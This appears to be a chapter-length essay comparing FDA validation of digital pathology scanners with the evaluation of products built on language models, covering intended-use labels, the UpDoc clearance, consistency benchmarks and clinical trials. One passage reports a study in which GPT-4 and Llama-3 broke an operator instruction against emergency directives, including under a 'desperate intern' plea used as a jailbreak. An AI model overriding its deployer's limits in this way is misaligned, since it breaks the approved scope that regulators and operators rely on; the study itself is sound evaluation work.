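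The Philips statement covers every organ, but Paige's covers one organ, one way of taking the sample and one question about it. They differ because the Philips scanner relies on the pathologist's skill, while Paige's software contributes part of the judgment. A pathologist who can recognize colon cancer on glass can probably recognize it on a good screen, so evidence from one organ is partly relevant to others. A program that has learned to find prostate cancer may have learned nothing useful about colons, and a pathologist's training can't make up for that. The evidence therefore has to cover the software's judgment, and collecting it is only practical for a narrow task.

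Generative models, by contrast, can serve many uses. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers, points out that a model trained to find tumor tissue in a biopsy image might work on several types of tissue and several kinds of imaging. The same model could also run a chatbot that discusses the pathology report with the patient. Evidence about the tumor finder would not apply to the chatbot, even though they share a model.

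### What the FDA regulates when it regulates AI

The FDA has authority over medical devices, including those that contain generative AI, but not over generative AI as such. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), it can regulate only software functions that meet the legal definition of a device. The 21st Century Cures Act excluded several functions from that definition, including software for hospital administration and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease. It also excluded some software that advises health care professionals, provided the professional can independently review the basis for the advice.

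The FDA's own papers make the same point. The 2024 paper notes that foundation models, meaning models that people can apply to many tasks, are generally not intended for use as devices. Other companies adapt them, and some of the resulting products are devices. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) describes a spectrum from generative products outside the FDA's purview to devices that are the focus of its oversight.

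Products for the same disease can differ in whether they need FDA review. In 2024 Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors. The feature analyzes a user's data and gives personalized wellness recommendations, and Dexcom told MedTech Dive that it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA before release. An app that tells a diabetic how much insulin to inject does need FDA review. In January 2026 the agency eased its oversight of wellness products and of software that supports clinical decisions (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*).

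The FDA warned in a 2024 paper that uncertainty about the limits of a device's output, as with open-ended software, can make it hard to confirm the bounds of its intended use. If the use isn't well defined, the agency may struggle to decide the device's risk class and which requirements apply. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA raised the possibility of testing such devices for competence, partly based on how doctors qualify.

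The EU's device regulation requires a provider to define, estimate, reduce and monitor the risks of its product. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that this approach clashes with the general capabilities a language model still has after a company has adapted it to a single medical task.

### Whether a chatbot keeps to its instructions

Most general chatbots come with a disclaimer that they are not for medical advice. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether a model would keep its output outside the scope of medical device regulation if it was told what that scope was.

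The researchers tested 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. Each session began with an instruction that told the model it was a support tool in a doctor's office, without FDA authorization. The model could give information to support a health professional, but it could not replace or direct the professional's judgment, and above all it could not issue specific directives in an emergency. The researchers then made three requests. The first was about preventive care, the second was about an emergency, and the third was a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do, which they intended as a jailbreak, a way of talking a model out of its rules. They covered five emergencies (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose) and ran each scenario five times on each model. They then repeated everything with a longer instruction that quoted 48 examples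 from FDA guidance.

An answer counted as device-like if it gave the kind of output that the instruction ruled out, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment in an emergency. These are the shares of answers that did:

| Request | GPT-4, short instruction | GPT-4, with 48 examples | Llama-3, short instruction | Llama-3, with 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care (final answers) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
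| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| "Desperate intern" | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Both models followed the rule in the preventive care sessions, where it was easy to follow, though in a few of them Llama-3 started to give device-like advice, then deleted it and apologized. In the emergencies GPT-4 broke the rule every time, and giving it 48 worked examples did not change the overall rate. The jailbreak, a plea from an intern, was mostly unnecessary. GPT-4 broke the rule somewhat less often after the plea than before it, but each figure is based on 25 answers from five scenarios, so the smaller differences may be chance.

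Much of the advice in the table was what a bystander should do, such as giving epinephrine for anaphylaxis, so the table is not a record of harm. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would have withheld that advice. Some of the advice, such as starting intravenous antibiotics, was suitable only for a trained clinician. The researchers judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but that is hard to reconcile with their own list of examples, in which Llama-3 suggests aspirin for an opioid overdose.

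The study has other limits, several of which Weissman and colleagues acknowledge. They tried only two ways of writing the instruction, and they tested the models on a job that neither developer claimed to offer. Both models are now several generations old. The examples came from 2022 guidance, and the FDA has since loosened its policy on this kind of software, so some of the same answers might no longer count as device-like. Still, the study is direct evidence that telling a model its intended use is a weak way to hold it to that use. The researchers conclude that regulators may need new methods of confining a model's output to an approved purpose, or a way to authorize decision support that isn't tied to specific purposes.

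### The narrow label on UpDoc

UpDoc, a small California company, put a narrow label on a product that talks to patients. On June 25, 2026, UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared what the company called the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). But a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, later told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI-enabled device.

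The FDA cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025, under the number K253281. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes prescription software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A health care provider uses a web portal to choose the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient can report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by speaking or typing to a "Conversation Service" called the UpDoc Agent. The software then computes the next dose from the provider's settings.

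The summary requires any later change under the company's preauthorized plan to keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs must always produce the same dose. It never mentions language models, but one that could give different doses for the same inputs could not meet this requirement.

Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) interprets the design as a conversational layer around a fixed calculator. It cites 2024 press coverage reporting that UpDoc's technology used GPT-4 and Google models, and company patents in which a clinical algorithm determines the dosing. Despite its title, the article leaves open whether the June announcement referred to K253281 or to a newer clearance the FDA had not yet published.

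If it was K253281, the company and the government may both be right, because they seem to disagree more about what to call the product than about what it does. In its 2024 paper, the FDA counted a device as generative only if generative methods were "integral to the device's output or functionality". An official could reasonably decide that a language model that only collects the numbers is not integral to a dose calculator. UpDoc could reply that its patients experience the product mainly as a conversation, and that its summary lists voice and chat among the key differences from the older device it named as its predicate.

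The narrow label saved UpDoc a great deal of work, because it did not have to show that its agent could diagnose anything or answer general questions about diabetes. The predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator into which patients type their readings. Both products fall under a regulation for "predictive pulmonary-function value calculators", which evidently covers other medical calculations too. UpDoc did not run a clinical trial for the application. It submitted software tests, cybersecurity tests and studies of whether patients and providers could use the interface safely.

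UpDoc also enforces part of its own label. According to the summary the FDA published with the clearance letter, the software "does not interpret or diagnose symptoms". If a patient reports a symptom that the provider's protocol covers, the software may adjust the dose, or it may lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the protocol doesn't cover the symptom, the software always locks on its own, whereas the Philips scanner relies on a pathologist to notice that a specimen is unsuitable.

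This protection depends on the conversation being recorded correctly. A patient who taps "shakiness" on a list classifies the symptom personally, but if the patient tells the agent "I came over all funny after lunch", the software has to decide whether that is a symptom and, if so, which one. That takes a little interpretation, whatever the FDA's decision summary calls it. The software could also mishear numbers, since "one fifteen" and "one fifty" sound alike and could lead to different doses. The summary gives no error rate for voice or chat entry. Innolitics similarly says that the main danger in such a design is now a model that extracts the wrong facts, rather than one that invents a dose.

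### Whether a usage policy can serve as a label

The developer of a general chatbot can't write a label like UpDoc's without excluding most of the product's uses. It has a usage policy instead, and it is unclear whether that can serve the same purpose. OpenAI's policy prohibits using its products for medical advice, according to Law360. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health, which works with health records that users upload and helps them understand test results and prepare for appointments. According to the announcement, ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

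The case for treating such statements as a label is stronger than it first appears. A device's label doesn't physically prevent other uses, and Philips can't stop a hospital from scanning a frozen section, whereas a chatbot can at least refuse a request. Because refusals are part of a product's design, they would also count under 801.4 as evidence that the developer means its stated policy. In Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry*, a commentator named Atkins expects that ChatGPT will never come under FDA regulation, because medicine is not its intended use. That has been correct so far, since MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots remain outside the agency's purview.

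*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026), by a student fellow and a law student at Harvard, applies the same regulation and reaches the opposite conclusion. OpenAI knows that users routinely ask ChatGPT about their health. The article argues that if ChatGPT Health has no guardrails to keep people from seeking a diagnosis, their absence is part of its design, and the FDA should treat the product as an unregulated device.

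The argument about knowledge is strong, because the exception for off-label use was written for doctors and authorized devices. The argument about missing guardrails is too broad. A camera company doesn't turn its cameras into medical devices by failing to stop doctors from photographing rashes. ChatGPT Health's intended functions are better evidence of intent than its missing guardrails, and a product that reads your medical records and explains your test results is quite different from a general writing assistant. Even so, under 801.4 such facts may show intent, but the FDA isn't required to act on them.

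A more practical objection is that users decide what a chatbot is for. *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, from the research institute Data & Society, says that language models regularly function as mental health tools and argues that this everyday use complicates the traditional notion of intended use. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for mental health. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* finds the same mismatch in health decisions generally, with the public increasingly using the models for clinical decisions despite disclaimers against it.

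A rule based on intent can also burden the more careful product. An opinion article in Reason (2025) opposes treating mental health chatbots as medical devices, on the grounds that regulation would hold back simple tools that help people. It describes Ash, a chatbot designed with expert input for sensitive conversations. A company like Ash's invites FDA review by stating openly what its product is for, while a company that disclaims any medical purpose for its general chatbot does not, even if people use it for the same conversations. Exempting the specialized products, as the article proposes, would remove that unfairness but leave both kinds unchecked.

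I think labels can be useful for some software built on a language model, despite the objection about users. UpDoc's label works reasonably well because the software can take only a few actions and stops when something unfamiliar comes up.

A more basic difference is that a device label like the Philips statement covers only what the company tested, while a usage policy allows everything the developer doesn't forbid, whether or not anybody has tested it. Even if users fully obeyed OpenAI's policy and the model refused every medical question, nobody could tell from the policy how well the model drafts a contract or checks a house's wiring diagram.

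## Bench tests of parts, whole systems and repeatability

The FDA expects a scanner maker to test its machine on the bench before asking pathologists to make diagnoses from its images. Engineers measure light, color, sharpness and speed, with no patient or diagnosis involved. FDA's *Technical Performance Assessment of Digital Pathology Whole Slide Imaging Devices* (2016) described the tests about a year before the agency authorized the Philips scanner. The document is guidance, so a company may use other methods, but the 2018 scanner regulation in eCFR's *Whole slide imaging system* requires some kind of bench results.

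### From the slide to the screen

The FDA lists eleven components, counting any hardware or software that processes the image between the glass slide and the pathologist's eye. A slide feeder loads the glass, a light source illuminates the tissue, lenses form an image, a motorized stage moves the slide, and a sensor turns the light into numbers. One program corrects exposure and color. Another joins thousands of small images into one, and a file format stores the result, usually in 1 to 20 gigabytes. The pathologist then needs viewing software, a computer and a display.

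The FDA specifies tests for six of the eleven components. To test the light source, an engineer puts a spectrometer where the slide would sit and records how much light arrives at each wavelength. The maker also has to state how much the brightness drifts during one scan, over a working day and over the life of the device. The tests for the lenses, stage and sensor come from international standards, some of them written for cameras and machine tools. The display has the longest list of tests, including a count and map of its defective pixels. The FDA mainly wants a description of the other five components, such as the file format and the computer.

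Good parts can still produce a bad image, because small errors combine. The FDA therefore also wants tests of the whole system, or of several parts in sequence, wherever testing single parts is impractical or would miss how they interact. Engineers give the system a known input, work out what a perfect scanner would make of it, measure what this scanner makes of it, and calculate the difference. Nobody has to build the perfect scanner, because a separate measurement of the input shows what its output would be. The FDA names six properties to test:

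- **Color.** The system scans a slide of colored patches, and an engineer compares the colors on the display with the patches' true colors. A maker may change colors on purpose but has to justify it.
- **Resolution.** This is how much fine detail survives from the slide to the image file.
- **Focus.** Scanners save time by focusing on a sample of points, so the maker has to show that the image is acceptably sharp even where the tissue is uneven.
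- **Tissue coverage.** Scanners skip blank glass, and the test measures how much of the tissue ended up in the image.
- **Stitching.** An engineer can photograph the area around a join again in one shot and compare it with the joined version.
- **Turnaround time.** This is the delay between a click and the finished picture. A microscope has no such delay, and the FDA thought that long or unpredictable waits might affect diagnosis.

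The FDA explains how to measure these errors but sets no limit on their size. Its published decision on the Philips scanner gives no figures either. It has about one sentence on each of the six properties, recording that Philips provided test data.

### The Philips precision study

Precision, or agreement between repeated measurements, is easy to check for an A1c test because a laboratory can measure the same blood twice and subtract one result from the other. A scanner produces a picture, so Philips had to test whether pathologists would see the same things in it each time. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, describes the company's method.

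Philips chose 21 features that pathologists look for in tissue, seven at each of three magnifications. The FDA's review of a later Philips scanner, tested in much the same way, lists the 21 features used in that test, including dividing cells, plasma cells and patches of dead tissue. For each feature, Philips took six small areas, or fields of view, from each of three organs, for a total of 378 fields. Another 21 fields contained two features each, which brought the total to 399 fields with 420 occurrences of the features.

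The pathologists viewed each field as a still image and ticked the features they saw on a list of ten, three of which were not part of the study. They waited at least two weeks between sessions, and Philips mixed in 210 extra fields to make the study fields harder to remember.

For the first comparison, each slide went through one scanner three times, with at least six hours between scans to let the scanner cool. For the second, three scanners at one site each scanned every slide. In both comparisons, three pathologists each read every feature three times. Three readings make three pairs, so 420 features and three pathologists gave 3,780 pairs. The third comparison used a different set of fields and three sites, each with its own scanner and its own pathologist, who read everything once.

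| Comparison | Pairs that agreed | Agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one system | 3,476 of 3,780 | 92.0% | 90.6% to 93.3% |
| Between systems at one site | 3,546 of 3,780 | 93.8% | 92.6% to 95.0% |
| Between sites | 1,136 of 1,260 | 90.2% | 87.9% to 92.4% |

The first two comparisons required the lower end of the confidence interval to be at least 85 percent, and Philips met that requirement easily. The between-site comparison had no pass mark, and Philips calculated its confidence interval for the FDA's reviewers.

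Measuring agreement by pairs makes the scanner look slightly more consistent than it was, because a set of three readings that isn't unanimous still contains one pair that agrees and two that don't. The 304 disagreeing pairs in the first comparison therefore came from 152 of the 1,260 sets. In about 88 percent of sets, the pathologist gave the same answer all three times.

The first two results also seem backwards, because three different scanners agreed with each other more often than one scanner agreed with itself. Different scanners should disagree at least as often. The pattern was stronger for the later Philips scanner, with 88.3 percent agreement within a system and 95.4 percent between systems. That study used different pathologists for each comparison, which suggests that much of the variation comes from the readers.

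Bauer, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *A multicenter study to evaluate the analytical precision by pathologists*, tried to separate variation caused by the scanner from variation caused by the pathologists. Leica made the scanner, paid for the study and employed several of its authors. When the scans varied, agreement was 97.1 percent within a system and 96.3 percent between systems at different sites. Three pathologists also each read one set of scans three times, with the images rotated but otherwise the same. They agreed with themselves 93.5 percent of the time and with each other 91.7 percent. These figures suggest that the scanner adds little to the pathologists' own inconsistency. But only one pathologist read each of the two scanner comparisons, and individual agreement rates for the three in the other group ranged from 89.2 to 96.0 percent, so a careful pathologist could account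 for much of the difference.

A precision study can also miss an error that the scanner makes every time. Two readings agree if both pathologists tick the feature or if neither does. A scanner that always blurred dividing cells beyond recognition could therefore produce 100 percent agreement on them. Philips's method of choosing fields made such an error even harder to find, because a field entered the study only after a pathologist confirmed that the feature was visible in the scanned image.

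### Why the FDA still wanted a clinical study

Philips had now tested the parts, the whole system and the consistency of what pathologists saw in its images. The FDA still required the clinical comparison with a microscope. It had warned companies in its 2016 guidance that bench tests alone would not show that a scanner was safe and effective.

The FDA gives the reason in *Digital Pathology Program*, an outline of its own research. Very few studies have linked a scanner's technical performance to how well pathologists diagnose with it, and there are no standard test methods for doing so. An engineer can measure how far a join is out of line, but nobody has established how far out it must be before a pathologist misses a tumor. The FDA acknowledges that a reader may not notice a bad join. The same error could also matter in one tissue and not in another, since a slight blur might hide a dividing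 cell but leave fat recognizable. Without knowing how such errors affect diagnosis, the FDA had no sound way to choose pass marks for the bench tests, so it relied on the clinical study.

Bench tests were enough for some later changes. When Philips replaced the display panel in 2019, the FDA's review listed safety testing and ten kinds of display measurement, but no new readings by pathologists. Philips later updated its image management software and tested the new version with the old scanner by comparing 252 regions from 42 slides, pixel by pixel. Every pixel was identical, so there was no need to study how a change in the image would affect diagnosis. The same application included a new scanner with a different camera system, which Philips tested in another clinical study of 952 cases.

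### What the parts of a language model would be

An examiner could separately test some parts of a product built on a language model, such as the filter that blocks certain requests, the search tool and the software that stores conversations. Such tests are worth having, especially if the alternative is to rely on a usage policy. In its scanner guidance, the FDA advised against relying mainly on labeling and training to control risk, and considered design changes more effective.

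The model at the center is harder to divide. Training adjusts its billions of numbers together, and engineers don't assign separate groups of them to tasks such as translation or work on contracts. An examiner therefore can't remove the part that reads wiring diagrams and test it separately.

Pretraining loss is the nearest equivalent to a bench measurement. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text during the first and largest stage of training. Like the spectrum of a lamp, it is precise and can be measured without judging what a good answer is. Developers want to use it to forecast how well a larger model will perform real tasks.

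*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) pooled existing data on such forecasts and found that task performance closely followed a straight-line trend in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. The overview in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and others get worse. More encouragingly, it also reports that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. That could help a developer compare its own experiments, but it is much less useful to an examiner comparing models from two companies, which train on different data.

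Better forecasting methods may improve on this. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicted models' accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard formula. It also worked for families of models that were not in its training data. But the network needs a model's earlier accuracy as well as its loss, so someone has to test the model's behavior before making a forecast.

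### A precision study for language models

An examiner can measure how consistently a model behaves without knowing anything about its parts. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) ran a study similar to the Philips study on 18 models. They wrote 544 tasks that most people find easy. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

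The tasks come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants. The variants change details such as names, wording or layout, but require the same skill and should be equally hard. Every model tried every task six times, without tools.

The ordinary score is the share of tries that were right. A stricter score is the chance that four tries, picked at random from the six, were all right. Suppose a model succeeds five times out of six. Its ordinary score on that task is 83 percent. But there are 15 ways to pick four tries from six, and only five of them avoid the failure, so its strict score is 33 percent. Multiplying the strict scores of all four tasks in a family gives the chance of 16 right answers out of 16. These are the averages for the five best models:

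| Model | Single try | Four tries at one task | All 16 tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% (±4.3) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% (±5.2) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% (±5.8) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% (±5.8) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% (±6.4) |

Repeating a task lowered these models' scores by at most two percentage points. Adding the variants lowered them by another 5 to 13 points, and the average for all 16 tries was 85.8 percent. Part of that drop occurs because 16 tries offer more chances to fail than four.

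The failures were also scattered, whereas a model that lacked a skill would tend to fail the whole family. The family scores of the top 12 models were only 2 to 8 points higher than they would have been if failures had been independent. In most families where one of these models made mistakes, it got three of the four tasks right on every try. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though reviewers had checked it and found nothing ambiguous. An examiner who tests a model on one wording of a question therefore learns rather little about how it will do on another.

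The choice of score could decide which models pass. If an examiner borrowed Philips's rule and required the lower end of the confidence interval to be at least 85 percent, eleven of the 18 models would pass on four tries at one task, but only GPT-6.2 Astra would pass on the whole family.

The comparison with Philips is rough, because Kelly and colleagues counted correct answers and Philips counted matching ones. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from tasks that a model got wrong on all six tries. A study that measured only repeatability would have recorded perfect agreement on any of those tasks where the model gave the same wrong answer each time.

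A model's score also depends on how long its user lets it reason before answering. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score fell from 80.5 to 63.1 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra's from 92.4 to 74.3 percent, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 2.5 points. A certificate would have to state the reasoning setting, much as the Philips decision lists the software versions. Extra reasoning raised scores much less on tasks with pictures, and mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of all wrong answers.

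The researchers kept a task only if at least one model in an earlier group had failed it, so the set consists of known weak spots, and none of these figures is an error rate for everyday use. Most of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting tasks, which makes the selection less unfair to them, but the tasks are still not typical.

The results also don't show that the models are less reliable than people. Human volunteers got 90.8 percent of the original tasks right, which is below the best models' single-try scores, even though the researchers had dropped every task that fewer than three of four people solved. Each volunteer tried a task only once, and none saw the variants, so there is no human score for 16 tries. The Philips precision study had a similar gap, because nobody read the same features repeatedly through a microscope.

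### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

A picture contains a definite number of mugs without steam, but many benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, are named after something less definite, such as reasoning or safety. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities they can't observe directly, such as personality.

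For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the other papers could not easily tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance. Reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the weaknesses are too common for this to change the overall conclusion.

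*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that when developers and researchers report results, they mostly treat a score on a set of mathematics problems as if it were mathematical ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on those questions and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

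The FDA's system tests avoid this trouble because engineers can establish what a perfect scanner would produce. An instrument can measure the true color of a patch, and everybody will accept the reading. No comparable instrument exists for "harmlessness", which Bean and colleagues cite as a contested term, so two examiners who disagree about how a perfectly harmless model would answer will find different errors in the same output.

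Even with an agreed definition, an examiner has to decide which tasks to include. Philips could search a laboratory's files for consecutive cases with the features it needed, because its product's intended use determined which kind of slide to look for. Only 17.1 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling, and 27.0 percent relied at least partly on data that was easy to get. The developer of a general-purpose model could do better by sampling its users' real requests, with their permission. Such a sample would represent current requests, but not those people will make once another company has built a new product on the model.

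## Comparing the new method with the old in a clinical study

Philips used a clinical trial to test whether patients would get the same diagnoses from a scanner as from a microscope, which neither the bench tests nor the precision study had shown. The trial ran from July 2015 to September 2016 at two academic centers and two commercial laboratories in the United States. Mukhopadhyay, Feldman and colleagues reported it in *Whole Slide Imaging Versus Microscopy for Primary Diagnosis in Surgical Pathology*.

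### How the Philips trial worked

Eight pathologists chose the trial's cases from reports at least a year old, to fill quotas that Philips had set after discussions with the FDA. The quotas covered 20 groups of organs and included more of the difficult cancers than a laboratory would normally see. For the colon and rectum, the quotas were 50 benign or inflamed biopsies, 50 biopsies of adenomas (benign growths that can turn into cancer), 40 biopsies of cancers and 10 cancers that surgeons had removed whole. The pathologists screened 12,338 cases and enrolled 2,000, rejecting most of the others because the quota was already full. Eight cases then dropped out for reasons such as a broken slide, leaving 1,992.

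Sixteen other pathologists, four at each site, diagnosed every case from their own site twice, once with a microscope and once on the screen. They worked in batches of 20 and alternated between the two methods. The plan left at least four weeks between a pathologist's two readings of a case, to allow time to forget it. The actual gaps ranged from 27 to 143 days. Each case should therefore have received eight diagnoses, but in 11 instances the pathologist gave none, which left 15,925 in total.

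The reference was the original diagnosis that the patient's doctors had received. Two pathologists from other institutions compared each new diagnosis with it, and a third settled their disagreements. These adjudicators saw only the written diagnoses and did not know which ones had been made on a screen. They recorded a major discordance if the difference would have changed the patient's treatment.

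| | Screen | Microscope |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 7,964 | 7,961 |
| Major discordances | 393 | 364 |
| Observed rate | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| Rate from the statistical model | 4.7% | 4.4% |

The statistical model allows for variation among sites, readers and cases. It estimated the difference between the two methods at 0.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.30 to 1.01. Philips had agreed that the scanner would pass only if the top of that interval was below 4 points, so it passed easily.

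Most of the discordances had little to do with the screen. In about 3 percent of the pairs of readings, the same pathologist disagreed with the original diagnosis both times. In another 157 pairs only the screen diagnosis was discordant, and in 127 only the microscope diagnosis was. The screen therefore had 30 more discordant readings than the microscope, out of almost 8,000. It was also slightly slower, averaging 84 seconds per case compared with 78.

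### What the margin allowed

An ordinary trial tests for a difference between two methods, and failing to find one proves very little. A trial with ten cases would usually miss a difference even if the new scanner was worse. A non-inferiority trial puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to rule out a difference as large as the margin. If it collects too few cases, the confidence interval will be wide and the product will probably fail.

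The 4-point margin was generous. Pathologists using microscopes had a major discordance rate of 4.6 percent, so a scanner could have nearly doubled that rate and still passed. Because the interval extended about 0.7 points on either side of the estimate, Philips could have passed with an observed difference of about 3.3 points, or about 330 extra treatment-changing discrepancies per 10,000 cases. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite a 2013 study of 607 cases to support the margin, but they don't justify it in terms of potential harm to patients.

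The Philips scanner did much better than it had to. It would also have passed with a margin of 1.5 points, and would have missed a margin of 1 point by only a hundredth of a point. The generous margin is therefore little reason to doubt this scanner, but it is more worrying for later products, which could be considerably worse and still be called non-inferior.

Careless work can also help a product pass a non-inferiority trial. If the pathologists had rushed through both sets of readings, both error rates would have risen for reasons unrelated to the scanner, and a real difference could have become harder to see. One protection is to limit the error rate itself as well as the difference. According to *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system*, trials of several earlier scanners did this by requiring the upper limit of the confidence interval for the screen's discordance rate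 to be 7 percent or less. The upper limit for the Philips scanner was 6.82 percent.

### Using the microscope's diagnosis as the answer

The reference diagnosis came from an earlier pathologist using a microscope, so the trial measured agreement with that pathologist rather than accuracy. If the pathologist had missed a cancer and a later reader found it on the screen, the trial would have counted a discordance against the scanner.

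Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reply that a validation study only has to show that a pathologist would make the same diagnosis either way. On that view, a wrong diagnosis on the screen is as good as a right one if the pathologist makes the same mistake with a microscope. That is a good answer if the hospital's only choice is between a scanner and a microscope. It also explains why Philips paid for 7,961 new microscope readings when it already had a microscope diagnosis for every case. Without them, the 4.9 percent would have looked like the scanner's error rate. The new readings showed that pathologists disagree with an earlier microscope diagnosis almost as often when they use a microscope.

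Earlier studies had made the screen look worse. In *A Systematic Analysis of Discordant Diagnoses in Digital Pathology*, Williams, DaCosta and colleagues (2017) collected 8,069 comparisons of a glass diagnosis with a screen diagnosis from 23 studies. The two differed in 335, and the glass diagnosis was preferred in 286 of those (85 percent). Only 28 of the differences could have caused moderate or major harm, but glass was preferred in 26 of them. In the Philips trial, by contrast, the screen diagnosis was the discordant one in only 55 percent of the pairs with only one discordant diagnosis.

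Better scanners may explain part of the gap, since most of the older studies scanned at half of Philips's magnification. Study design probably matters too. If a study treats the original glass diagnosis as correct and has pathologists reread each case only on the screen, nearly every disagreement will count against the screen.

The Philips trial may still make the scanner look better than it would in routine use. The enrolling pathologists chose the slides that showed the diagnosis, on average fewer than two per case, so the readers had to recognize disease on those slides but rarely had to search a large stack for a tiny tumor. Williams and colleagues attributed about a tenth of the disagreements in their review to a small object that the pathologist could not find on the screen. Technicians in the Philips trial also rescanned faulty images, up to five times, before any reader saw them.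 A careful laboratory would rescan too, but perhaps not as many times.

### Who paid, and what the Roche trial found

Philips paid for the trial. Three of the paper's authors were Philips employees, two were paid consultants to the company, and several readers were paid to take part. Blinding kept the adjudicators from favoring the scanner, but the readers knew when they were looking at a screen, so any who wanted the scanner to succeed could have read those images a little more carefully.

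Other companies' trials had similar results, which is the best answer to this concern. They were also company trials, but a flaw peculiar to Philips would not have helped its competitors. Borowsky, Glassy and colleagues tested a Leica scanner on 2,045 cases and reported major discrepancy rates of 3.64 percent on the screen and 3.20 percent with a microscope, a difference of 0.44 percentage points (−0.15 to 1.03).

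Roche's trial, published in 2025, followed much the same plan, with 2,047 cases, four sites, 16 readers and a 4-point margin. The rates were higher, at 8.00 percent on the screen and 7.39 percent with a microscope. The difference was 0.61 points (−0.35 to 1.59), so Roche's scanner also passed. The FDA's summary of the trial gives one interval for this difference in its text and another in a table. The one in the table matches Roche's paper, and both are well inside the margin.

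Roche's scanner would have failed the 7 percent limit on major discrepancies used in earlier trials. Roche had not adopted that limit, and its paper questions whether the limit means much by itself, because the microscope had nearly the same rate. The paper attributes the high rates to the COVID-19 pandemic. The four sites were short of staff and did not condense the original diagnoses, some of which ran to thousands of characters, so the adjudicators had to compare a long report with a reader's short answer. Major discrepancies occurred in 9.60 percent of readings when the original diagnosis was long and in 5.48 percent when it was short.

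Two Roche employees later compared each pathologist's screen diagnosis directly with the same pathologist's microscope diagnosis and found a major disagreement in 4.77 percent of pairs. When they used the original diagnosis only to settle those disagreements, the screen's rate fell to 2.97 percent. The explanation is plausible, but the company devised this analysis after seeing the results, and its own staff did the judging.

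The dispute matters beyond Roche because it shows how much a measured error rate depends on the people who judge the errors. The discrepancy rate for screen diagnoses ranged from 3.7 to 13.1 percent across teams of adjudicators. The difference between the two methods varied less, because each team's habits affected both. This is a strong argument for including the old method in a trial. But a limit on the error rate is still useful, because it is meant to catch carelessness that affects both methods equally.

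Roche's study also lost more data. Only 92.4 percent of the possible readings reached a final judgment, and most of the rest didn't because a reader wanted more information or a specialist's opinion. The screen apparently didn't cause more of the losses. If it had, that would be alarming, because the missing share is almost twice the margin. A second analysis that included more of the readings had nearly equal numbers for the two methods and gave a difference of 0.62 points.

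By November 2024, six scanner systems had been through trials of this kind, and the microscope did slightly better in all six. If the methods were really equal, all six trials would favor the same method only about once in 32 times. In a rough pooling of the Philips, Leica and Roche results, the microscope was ahead by 0.44 percentage points, with an interval from about 0.04 to 0.84. So the screen is probably worse by about four cases in a thousand, at least when the original microscope diagnosis is the standard. Roche's paper suggests that this is because pathologists are more used to their microscopes.

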